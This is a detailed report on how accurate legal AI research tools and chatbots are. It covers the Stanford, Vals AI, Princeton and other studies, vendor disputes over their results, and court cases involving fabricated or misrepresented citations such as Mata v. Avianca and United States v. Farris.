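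The tools also did some things well. When one question relied on a Supreme Court decision about the deadline for certain whistleblower lawsuits, Lexis+ AI pointed out that Congress had since changed the statute and cited the new section.

### The dispute over the results

The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the team had used Ask Practical Law AI for a job it wasn't meant to do. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a large law firm, agreed and tested Westlaw's tool. In the paper, Practical Law's tool had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case. Westlaw's tool correctly responded that she did not dissent.

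Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the team, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) added the new results on May 30. The objection that the study had tested the wrong product was fair, but Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many hallucinated answers as Practical Law's, as well as about twice as many accurate ones.

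Thomson Reuters next objected to the Stanford study's questions. *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that the company announced in June that the Westlaw tool had been about 90% accurate in internal tests. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, explained on the company's blog that the tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford results were worse partly because the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

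Both results could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as some of the marketing implied. They don't offer their rates as an estimate of how often the tools fail in everyday use, and they reply that only the vendors know what customers ask. Dahn's post includes neither the questions nor the grading rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

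Much of the argument is about what "hallucination" means. Dahn said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and explained that the tools then seldom make up a case or a statute. That can be true of a tool that hallucinates on a third of questions by the Stanford definition. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Pfeifer explained that users can open the linked document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would keep that promise. They also mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, which would break it.

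LexisNexis also objected that the researchers had never contacted the company and had tested a version that it replaced in late April 2024. The paper acknowledges that its results don't cover the new version. Despite its objections, LexisNexis publicized the comparison with its competitor, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

The two sides also disagree about how harmful these errors are. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer low-risk, because anyone who reads the cited case will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Dahn is right about many of the examples above. Anyone who read all of *Winter Rose* would see that the defendant had not won. But reading *Reynolds* would not necessarily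 reveal that a later decision had overruled the *Casey* standard it describes. Dahn concedes that checking the cited sources isn't always enough when an answer is entirely wrong, which he calls rare. He also expects that every answer will need checking even when only 1% contain errors.

### Tests since then

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares three smaller legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web, and with practicing lawyers, who could use anything except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, along with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored each response for accuracy, quality of sources and presentation, without knowing where it came from.

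The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The 69% often cited for the lawyers is their overall score, which combines all three criteria. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall.

The lawyers may have lost points for brevity. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofits, they gave a short answer that left out the exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. The lawyers did better when a question depended on context. One question about California law mentioned a "sponsor" and an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized these as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they treated it as a real estate question.

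The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for sources. This part of the test comes closest to measuring whether answers cite binding authority. Under Vals AI's scoring guide, an answer gets two points out of three if it cites a lower court when a higher one has ruled, or a court from a nonbinding jurisdiction.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's didn't fall at all. There were only 14 such questions, too few to say much about any one product. The study also made the first step of the pipeline easier than it is in practice, because each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law". One instruction named the wrong jurisdiction by accident. The lawyers and three of the four AI products answered under the right law anyway, but Vals AI dropped the question from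 the results.

A randomized trial led by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz studied the work people produce with these tools. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students each completed six assignments, such as a client email or a legal memo. The trial randomly assigned each student two to do without AI, two with Vincent (a legal tool that retrieves sources) and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. (In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, Clio, which now owns Vincent, gives the number of students as 137.) LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments.

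According to LLRX, work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. This is good evidence that retrieval helps in practice, but the students could correct mistakes before handing in their work, so it doesn't show that Vincent's own answers were as reliable as a student's research.

The most recent of these studies, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight systems that the researchers built by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked the systems 317 questions about the EU's privacy regulation (the GDPR) and a French-language civil code, then split each answer into factual claims and counted those that lacked support.

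The best system used word matching and GPT-5. On the privacy questions, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. On the civil code, 1.2% of its claims were unsupported, and 8% of its answers had at least one. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, had an unsupported claim in nearly half of their answers.

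The search method also affected the results, but not consistently. When Das and colleagues replaced word matching with similarity search on the privacy questions, the share of GPT-5's answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20% to 36%, while GPT-4's fell from 31% to 20%. Their stricter measure, which counts only contradicted claims, is higher than the looser one in several cases. That should be impossible if contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones, so those figures are hard to interpret.

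Unlike in the Stanford test, false premises led to high hallucination rates on a separate set of questions that legal experts wrote by hand. The study provides little evidence about binding authority, because only 3 of its 317 main questions depended on a jurisdiction or date and neither source is case law.

Jurisdiction is the whole subject of Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*. They took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, removed any sign of where they had happened, and asked three chatbots to solve each one under the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The chatbots, which were current in late 2024, had to name a law and summarize it from memory. Lawyers then looked up the law and compared:

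| City | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Nearly all the laws the chatbots named were real, and most of the errors were in the section number or the summary. The chatbots were wrong 39% of the time when they cited Australia's national employment statute, and every time they cited the state tenancy statute of New South Wales. One likely reason for the difference is that the models had seen less text about smaller jurisdictions.

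Almost 90% of the answers cited statutes or regulations and only 1.4% cited cases, so the study doesn't measure how reliable chatbots are on precedent. A research assistant that retrieves the statute should also make fewer of these mistakes, so the results are mainly a warning about what happens when the search finds nothing useful and the model relies on memory. Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and found that the more often a chatbot repeated the same answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain an error.

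### Why the percentages don't share a scale

Vals AI gave partial credit, from zero to three points per answer, so its scores can't be converted directly into error rates. A score of 80% is an average of 2.4 points, which a product could reach with four perfect answers and one worthless one, or with two perfect answers and three that contained minor errors. LLRX reads the scores as meaning that roughly one answer in five contains errors, but in the second case three in five would. For the same reason, these figures don't show that legal AI went from 33% wrong in 2024 to 20% wrong in 2025.

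The studies also disagree about what counts as a failure:

| Study | Who or what gave the answers | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Commercial tools, spring 2024 | Answers with any false statement or unsuitable source |
| Vals AI | Smaller legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers, July 2025 | Points for accuracy, with partial credit |
| Schwarcz trial | Students working with a tool | Quality of the finished work, and the errors left in it |
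| Das and colleagues | Systems built for research | Unsupported claims, or answers that contain one |
| Curran and colleagues | Chatbots without retrieval, late 2024 | Errors in naming or summarizing a law |

An answer could state the law correctly and clearly but cite a real decision from the wrong circuit and miss the controlling one. Magesh and colleagues would count that answer as a hallucination. Under Vals AI's rules, it could earn full marks for accuracy and presentation and two points out of three for its sources, for an overall score of 87%. Das and colleagues check whether claims have support but not whether the source is binding, so they might find nothing wrong. A student in the Schwarcz trial might have replaced the citation before anyone graded the answer.

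The studies' results can't be converted to a common scale, because their questions, tools and dates also differ. Williams reaches the same conclusion about the research as a whole and adds that it doesn't measure how likely users are to catch errors. Comparisons within a study are safer, so it is reasonable to conclude that Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than Westlaw's tool on the Stanford questions, or that ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as three legal products on the Vals questions.

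### The products on sale now

Thomson Reuters now sells its assistant as CoCounsel Legal. According to the company's *Legal AI Tools Essential for Attorneys*, it bases its answers on Westlaw and Practical Law and cites sources that users can open and verify. Its February 2026 *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* announces a Canadian version of Westlaw Advantage with a feature called Deep Research, which the company describes as agentic. In an agentic tool, the model generally plans several searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next. That could fix some of the failures described above, since a model that finds *Finley* can then search for later Supreme Court decisions about phones, but only testing can show whether it does so reliably.

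LexisNexis has added an assistant, Protégé, to Lexis+ AI. If it works as described, the company's Point of Law Graph would address the *Reynolds* problem by tracking individual points of law.

The independent tests described here provide little evidence of how well these products do legal research. The Stanford results are from the spring of 2024. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in Vals AI's first study, published in February 2025, which covered tasks such as summarizing documents but not case-law research. LexisNexis withdrew from that study and told Artificial Lawyer, for *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), that the Protégé upgrade had made the results out of date. Neither company took part in the October study of legal research, and vLex, which then owned Vincent, pulled out before publication.

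Vals AI lets any company withdraw its product before the results appear. That probably persuades more companies to take part, but the published scores may leave out products that did badly. Buyers can't easily measure performance themselves. Stanford HAI reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one AI product without getting hard numbers, because checking the answers took so much work.

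## Citations to cases that do not exist

A research assistant that retrieves real decisions may still misread them, but a chatbot that writes from memory has no decisions to consult and can invent cases. Many lawyers first learned of this risk from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers for a man suing the airline filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" and Hicks reports that appeals courts have started quoting this line to other lawyers.

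People occasionally cited made-up cases before there were chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a 2009 example from the federal court in Puerto Rico. But a chatbot can produce a dozen made-up citations in a few seconds, all perfectly formatted.

### How a model makes up a case

A language model writes a citation one fragment at a time, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) write the probability of each fragment as Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁], the chance of xₙ given everything before it. The case name therefore influences the volume number, and both influence the page number. If the name is false, the model continues with numbers that would suit a case of that name, court and year.

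Small chances of error also add up. Suppose a model has the right name for an obscure case and a 90% chance of getting each of the volume, page and year right. If those chances are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Randomness is not the main cause. Models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they choose a less likely fragment. Dahl and colleagues ran most of their tests at zero, where a model always chooses the most likely fragment, and the models still made false statements most of the time. For an obscure case, the most likely fragment can be wrong.

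A model could also write that it doesn't know a suitable case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research that attributes models' failure to do this to how developers train and test them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. If the test instead deducted c points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above c/(1 + c). With a nine-point penalty, that threshold is 90%. A false citation in a brief is harmful enough that a lawyer would want a high penalty, but many tests have none.

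Demir's experiment shows the same tendency in recent models. Each question was a passage from a real opinion that cited a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from five candidates or answer that none fit. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. The six text-generating models still chose a holding in many of those questions, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. The models ran on low reasoning settings and were choosing from a list, so these figures don't show how often they would invent a case in a brief.

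### A real number under the wrong name

Some false citations are easy to catch. In a Nevada lawsuit, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist.

This one, from the Princeton study, is harder:

*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)

If an invented case is cited as 995 F.2d 348, a lawyer who types that number into a database will find a real decision, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer or program that checks only whether the number leads to a case will miss the error. Catching it requires comparing the names, which takes some judgment because lawyers shorten case names and the name of a case can change on appeal.

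In a lawsuit against Colgate-Palmolive, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, dated March 27, 2019, and gave a Westlaw number for it. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York federal court decision dated March 28, 2019. The dates are only a day apart, so the date wouldn't have made a reader suspicious.

False citations can include accurate details. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief in an Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits that cited three nonexistent cases, *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*. Each citation had a case number and the initials of a real judge of the federal court in Arizona, and Colvin and Berryhill both ran the Social Security Administration. The judge hearing the appeal found that 12 of the brief's 19 citations were "fabricated, misleading,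 or unsupported". *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in academic references, citing an early study which found that fabricated references often combined real authors with invented titles.

### How often models invent cases

Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how often language models hallucinate about case law. They asked four models about a random sample of cases from all three levels of the federal courts, with questions ranging from whether a case existed to what it had held. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between. The models did better on newer cases, better-known cases, and cases from more prominent courts.

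These rates measure false answers rather than invented citations, and they describe models from 2023. They were probably too low even then. For questions about a case's holding, Dahl and colleagues asked the model twice and counted a hallucination if the answers contradicted each other. This method can miss errors, because two matching answers can both be wrong. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these answers by hand and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination, compared with 115 under the original labels.

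The Princeton study measured invented citations directly. Liu and colleagues collected real court filings that contained AI fabrications and worked backward to 92 prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, the user asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees, gives the woman's reasons, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name didn't match the reporter number, but not if a real case was cited for a point it doesn't support.

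The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Even a low rate matters in a long brief. If each citation has a chance p of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the three rates above, this gives:

| Model | False citations | Expected number in a brief with 20 citations | Chance of at least one in 20 | Chance of at least one in 40 |
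|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 5 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o (best release) | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% | 93% |

The errors probably aren't independent. A model with little information about a topic is likely to cite several nonexistent cases in the same brief, as in the Arizona appeal. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of false citations, but it means that fewer briefs contain any. In the extreme case, where the citations in a brief are either all real or all false, only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's briefs would contain any false ones. The true figure is most likely between 6.57% and 74%.

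The table also shows why document length matters. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document, so the number of false ones can grow even if the rate doesn't. Newer models also cite lesser-known cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited by more than 500 other cases, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. A judge is likely to recognize a landmark case but may never have heard of a lesser-known one, so more citations need to be looked up.

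The figures don't really support attributing the rise in GPT-5.1's fabrication rate to these obscure cases, since the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases of all and included the release with the lowest rate. The study doesn't explain the rise, and may overstate it slightly by comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of its predecessors rather than a typical one. The safer conclusion is that fabrication didn't steadily disappear as the models improved.

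### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and no one seems to have repeated the Princeton experiment with its successors. The closest recent test on American cases is *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), which asked 21 models to supply citations from memory. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. This rate isn't comparable to the 6.57%, because the models had to recover the particular authorities in a real opinion, whereas a model doing a drafting task can choose cases it knows well. A concrete answer that had little overlap with those authorities counted as misleading.

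Two studies from autumn 2026 cover newer models but test mainly legislation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% were to provisions that don't exist, but another 45.2% were to real provisions that didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct. In *NitiBench+* (2026), which covers Thai statutes, the best models almost never invented a section, even when working from memory. One weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, invented sections in 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training did so in 11.1%.

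*NitiBench+* also tested the models with a search tool. All 13 proprietary models then had rates of invented citations at or near zero. Some small models still invented sections, in some cases about a fifth or more of those they cited, because they rarely or never used the tool.

The best current models probably invent fewer American cases too, especially when they search, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. A country has a limited number of statutes, with sections numbered in order, while American courts have published millions of decisions, most of which few people write about.

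### Counting the cases that courts catch

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications. According to Demir, it contained 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by November 23.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. These counts don't show which group is more careless, because no one knows how many documents each group wrote with AI.

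The total counts decisions rather than invented cases. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. One entry, from a New York civil court in July 2025, lists four fabricated cases and eight misrepresented ones in a filing by a lawyer who used Microsoft Copilot. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. Some entries record only a warning.

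The database usually doesn't identify which tool was to blame. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was the most commonly named tool, with about 57 mentions, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't be used to rank the tools because they depend on how many people use each one.

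UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three counts from early June. Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. All three depend on a court noticing the problem and writing about it, so they miss false citations that nobody checks or that a judge silently ignores.

### Are there fewer now?

The number of decisions per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

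Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe the number of affected filings as steadily growing. Both descriptions can be right, because there were more decisions in 2026 than in 2025, even though the number fell from quarter to quarter during 2026. The Princeton graph also shows a running total, which can't go down.

Some of the latest decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 entries, from 2,184 on October 10 to 2,334 on November 23. At most 117 of those can come from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions added late. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise, and the fourth quarter had more than five weeks left after November 23. Courts also take time to respond to a filing, so even a complete count for the autumn would partly reflect documents written in the summer.

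Meanwhile, more people are using AI to write court documents. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. If use is growing while detected fabrications stay level or fall, the share of AI-written filings with a detected fabrication is falling faster than the count. That would fit Charlotin's explanation, but also the possibility that judges have become less inclined to write about every false citation.

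Better models may not make people check more carefully, because a model that is nearly always right gives users less reason to look up every citation. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer in Alabama who promised not to cite made-up cases again and broke the promise in the next sentence. It also reports an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT was bad at summarizing academic sources and at complex mathematics. The students checked its summaries more often but not its mathematics, partly because they trusted it with numbers and partly because they were short of time.

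### An invented case on Westlaw and Lexis

Castel attached to his opinion in *Mata* a copy of one of the false cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, supposedly a decision of the Eleventh Circuit. The copy was watermarked with an instruction not to cite it as legal authority. Westlaw and Lexis add new opinions quickly, and both loaded the full text of *Varghese* along with the rest of Castel's opinion. They also added hyperlinks to the citations in *Varghese*, and these links led to other fake cases.

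A UNC law librarian read the opinion the night it came out, saw that Castel had attached a fake case, and suspected that the databases might have trouble with it. The librarian wrote to contacts at both companies the next morning. Within a few days, the companies had removed the searchable text, added a disclaimer and replaced the case with an image of it. As of June 2026, the only other court to have cited *Varghese* was the Fifth Circuit, in a decision disciplining a lawyer over AI fabrications.

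Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses suspected fabrications. Westlaw's current warning refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel". In June, Lexis began replacing its older warning with one that has a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. Lexis also plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the problem is the case, its name, a quotation or the holding.

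The false citations stay in the text because they are part of what the court wrote, but they aren't supposed to have links. When a false citation uses a real reporter number, both databases have sometimes linked the made-up name to the real case at that number. A reader who followed such a link from *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* would arrive at *Malcolm*, and a program that counted the link would wrongly add a citation to *Malcolm*'s total.

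### When a court relies on an invented case

Castel knew that *Varghese* was false, but the trial judge in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, unknowingly relied on two cases that don't exist. The judge had refused to reopen a woman's divorce, in an order that her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. (Judges often ask the winning side to prepare the order.) The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025.

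The following month, two federal judges withdrew decisions. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix that misstated the results of real cases and included quotations that weren't in them. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs, in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The known errors were mostly in quotations and facts, so these decisions are less clear examples of invented cases than *Shahid*, but they show that material from a chatbot can enter a decision through the judge's own staff.

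False citations are more dangerous in a court order than in a brief because lawyers have good reason to trust what courts write. The databases' labels don't handle this problem well. Westlaw's notice that the citations "are not attributable to the Court" is true of *Mata* but not of an order in which the judge relied on them.

A false citation in a court order can also mislead someone who is trying to check whether the cited case exists. If a case is missing from a free database, it makes sense to look for other opinions that cite it, as GPT-5 sometimes did when Liu and colleagues tested it as a citation checker. This works only if those opinions are reliable. In *Shahid*, the higher court looked up the cases after the wife appealed, but many trial court orders are never appealed, so their citations may never be checked.

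## Real cases cited for what they do not support

Anyone who looks up a made-up case will find nothing, but the name, volume and page in an unsupported citation all lead to a real case. The opinion either doesn't contain what the writer claims or contains it in a form that can't establish the point. By October, such citations had turned up in 933 of the matters in Charlotin's database.

### What can go wrong with a real case

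The errors differ mainly in how much of the opinion someone has to read to find them:

| Form | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | Words in quotation marks that appear nowhere in the opinion | Searching the opinion for the words |
| Reversed holding | Citing *Doo v. Packwood* for the trial court's finding, which the appeals court overturned | Reading how the case ended |
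| Stretched holding | Citing *Riley* as having decided that border officers need a warrant | Reading the facts and the reasoning |
| Overstated force | Presenting a dissent, a dictum, another state's decision or an overruled rule as controlling law | Checking who wrote the passage, in which court, and what has happened since |

An invented quotation is a serious error even when the accompanying statement of the law is accurate, because judges and lawyers often argue over a court's exact words. A real quotation can also misrepresent the law, as in *Winter Rose*, where the quoted words were in the opinion but belonged to the argument that the court rejected.

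Whether a citation overstates a case's authority depends on how the writer introduces it. At trial, Spears's lawyer could properly have cited the Ohio decision as a better-reasoned view from another court, but presenting it as the rule for federal courts in Texas would have been false, even if the lawyer quoted it accurately.

A stretched holding is harder to identify because lawyers are supposed to read helpful cases generously. Lawyers may argue, for example, that *Riley*'s warrant requirement for cell phone searches should extend to the border, but they may not present that extension as settled law.

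### Two cases and three quotations

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to calculate a recommended sentence, add two levels for a defendant who led or supervised others. The trial judge applied that increase, and Farris appealed it. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed the main brief on October 21, 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1572*, 2026), and later filed a reply.

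The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided on April 3, leaves the sentence for another day and deals only with the briefs. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. When they read the briefs, they found three quotations that they could not trace:

- The brief quoted the Guidelines' commentary as explaining that "mere presence or knowledge of the offense" does not make someone a participant.
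- It quoted *United States v. Washington* (2013) as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient."
- It quoted *United States v. Anthony* (2002) as finding "no evidence" that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone else.

All three sources are real, but none contains the quoted words. The judges then searched for the same or similar language in other legal authorities and found none. This made it unlikely that someone had innocently attributed a genuine quotation to the wrong case or made a similar mistake.

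The brief also misdescribed the cases themselves. It said that in *Washington* the Sixth Circuit had reversed a leadership increase on similar facts, but the court had upheld one. The brief cited page 985, and anyone who turned back one page from there would have found the ruling upholding the increase, which is on pages 983 and 984.

The error about *Anthony* is subtler. The court did throw out a leadership increase in that case, so a lawyer who checked only the outcome would have missed the error. But it was a different increase, meant for leaders of larger operations, and the court rejected it on a narrow point about how to count for that purpose, which had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had even conceded that he was a director and supervisor, the opposite of what the invented quotation suggests.

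Both were published Sixth Circuit decisions, but one had reached the opposite result and the other was irrelevant. If the descriptions had been accurate, Farris would have had two helpful precedents from the court hearing his appeal.

On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI helped, and how he checked the citations. Howe admitted the errors. The judges thanked him for his candor but held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", because the court had received false quotations and misleading arguments. They took him off the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. A new lawyer had to start the briefs again, which delayed the decision in Farris's case.

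This reasoning seems right, because a judge who believed the brief's account of *Washington* would have been as wrong about the law as one who believed in a made-up case with the same holding.

### What *Farris* establishes about CoCounsel

The facts about Howe are well established because he supplied them. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, about two months before the main brief. An unnamed staff member uploaded trial court documents to the program to produce a first draft. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours and repeated the process for the reply. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program and had never used it this way for an appeal, and he conceded that he had not adequately checked the draft. He had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined.

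Much less is known about the tool. Howe conceded that AI had produced the three quotations, and the judges accepted this. They had no need to examine CoCounsel to decide what to do about its user, and their opinion includes no prompt, search log or copy of the first draft. It therefore leaves several questions open:

- Did CoCounsel retrieve *Washington* and *Anthony* and misread them, or write about them without opening them?
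- Did the staff member ask it to research the law, or only to turn the uploaded documents into a brief?
- Did the draft come with a warning or with links to the cases?
- What did Howe change in six hours?

For preventing the error, the most important question is whether the tool retrieved the opinion in *Washington*. If it had the text and still reported the wrong outcome, better search would not have helped. Magesh and colleagues saw errors of that kind in an earlier Westlaw product. If it never retrieved the opinion, it failed more like a chatbot writing from memory, and making it retrieve each case before describing it might have fixed the problem.

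*Farris* shows that a brief drafted with CoCounsel, an established legal product, can contain false quotations. It doesn't show that such errors are typical, and one brief can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have drafted with CoCounsel. Sources are also cautious about attributing the quotations to the product. AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in its headline, and the lawyer Michael Berman put a question mark in his title, *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?* (2026). Berman calls hallucinations "old news" and singles out this case because it involved a major AI program.

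### A second Westlaw matter

In October 2026 the problem came up again in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in the federal court for the Eastern District of New York. PacerMonitor (2024) shows that Alyssa Mercante sued Jeff Tarzia in December 2024 and lists the case under assault, libel and slander, before Judge Margo Brodie. Demir, citing an October 2 order, reports that the person who wrote some of the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

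Demir uses the case to argue that the failures researchers measured in legal research tools now turn up in court. He describes it in one sentence, without identifying the author, the tool or the propositions. The admission that nobody checked the tool's output doesn't establish that the output was wrong. On this account, *Mercante* is decent evidence of how some people use these tools but weak evidence of how reliable they are.

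### Why a working link can hide the error

If Howe's brief to the Sixth Circuit had linked every case, a reader who clicked on *Washington* would have found a published decision with the right name, from the right court, about the right section of the Guidelines. A search limited to Sixth Circuit decisions would have kept it in the results. These facts give the reader reason to trust the citation, but they don't show whether the court reversed the increase or upheld it.

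Looking up a case takes seconds, but finding out what it decided can mean reading thirty pages. A lawyer with forty citations and a deadline will be tempted to look up each case without reading it. Links add to the temptation by removing the work of finding a case, though the lawyer still has to read it.

An invented quotation can fit an argument better than a real one. Judges write about the facts in front of them, so a genuine quotation often needs trimming or explaining before it helps in another case, whereas a model can produce the sentence the argument needs. The words attributed to *Anthony* were very nearly Farris's own defense. Howe worked on the draft for six hours without finding the errors. Rereading a brief for flow and logic is a poor way to find false quotations, because they may read more smoothly than the text around them.

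The quotations were the easiest errors to prove in *Farris* because the judges could search for the exact words and find nothing. If the draft had paraphrased instead, its claim about *Washington* would still have been false, but someone would have had to read the opinion to discover that. With *Anthony*, they would also have had to understand why the court ruled as it did. Dahn argues that people who open the cited case will notice a mistake, which is convincing for *Washington* but much less so for *Anthony*.

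The difficulty probably affects the statistics too. A database search that returns nothing is strong evidence that a case was invented, but to show that a real case doesn't support a point, an opponent has to explain the case, and the other side may dispute the explanation. Some unsupported citations must pass as ordinary advocacy, so the count of 933 matters likely misses a larger share of them than the count of invented cases misses of invented cases.

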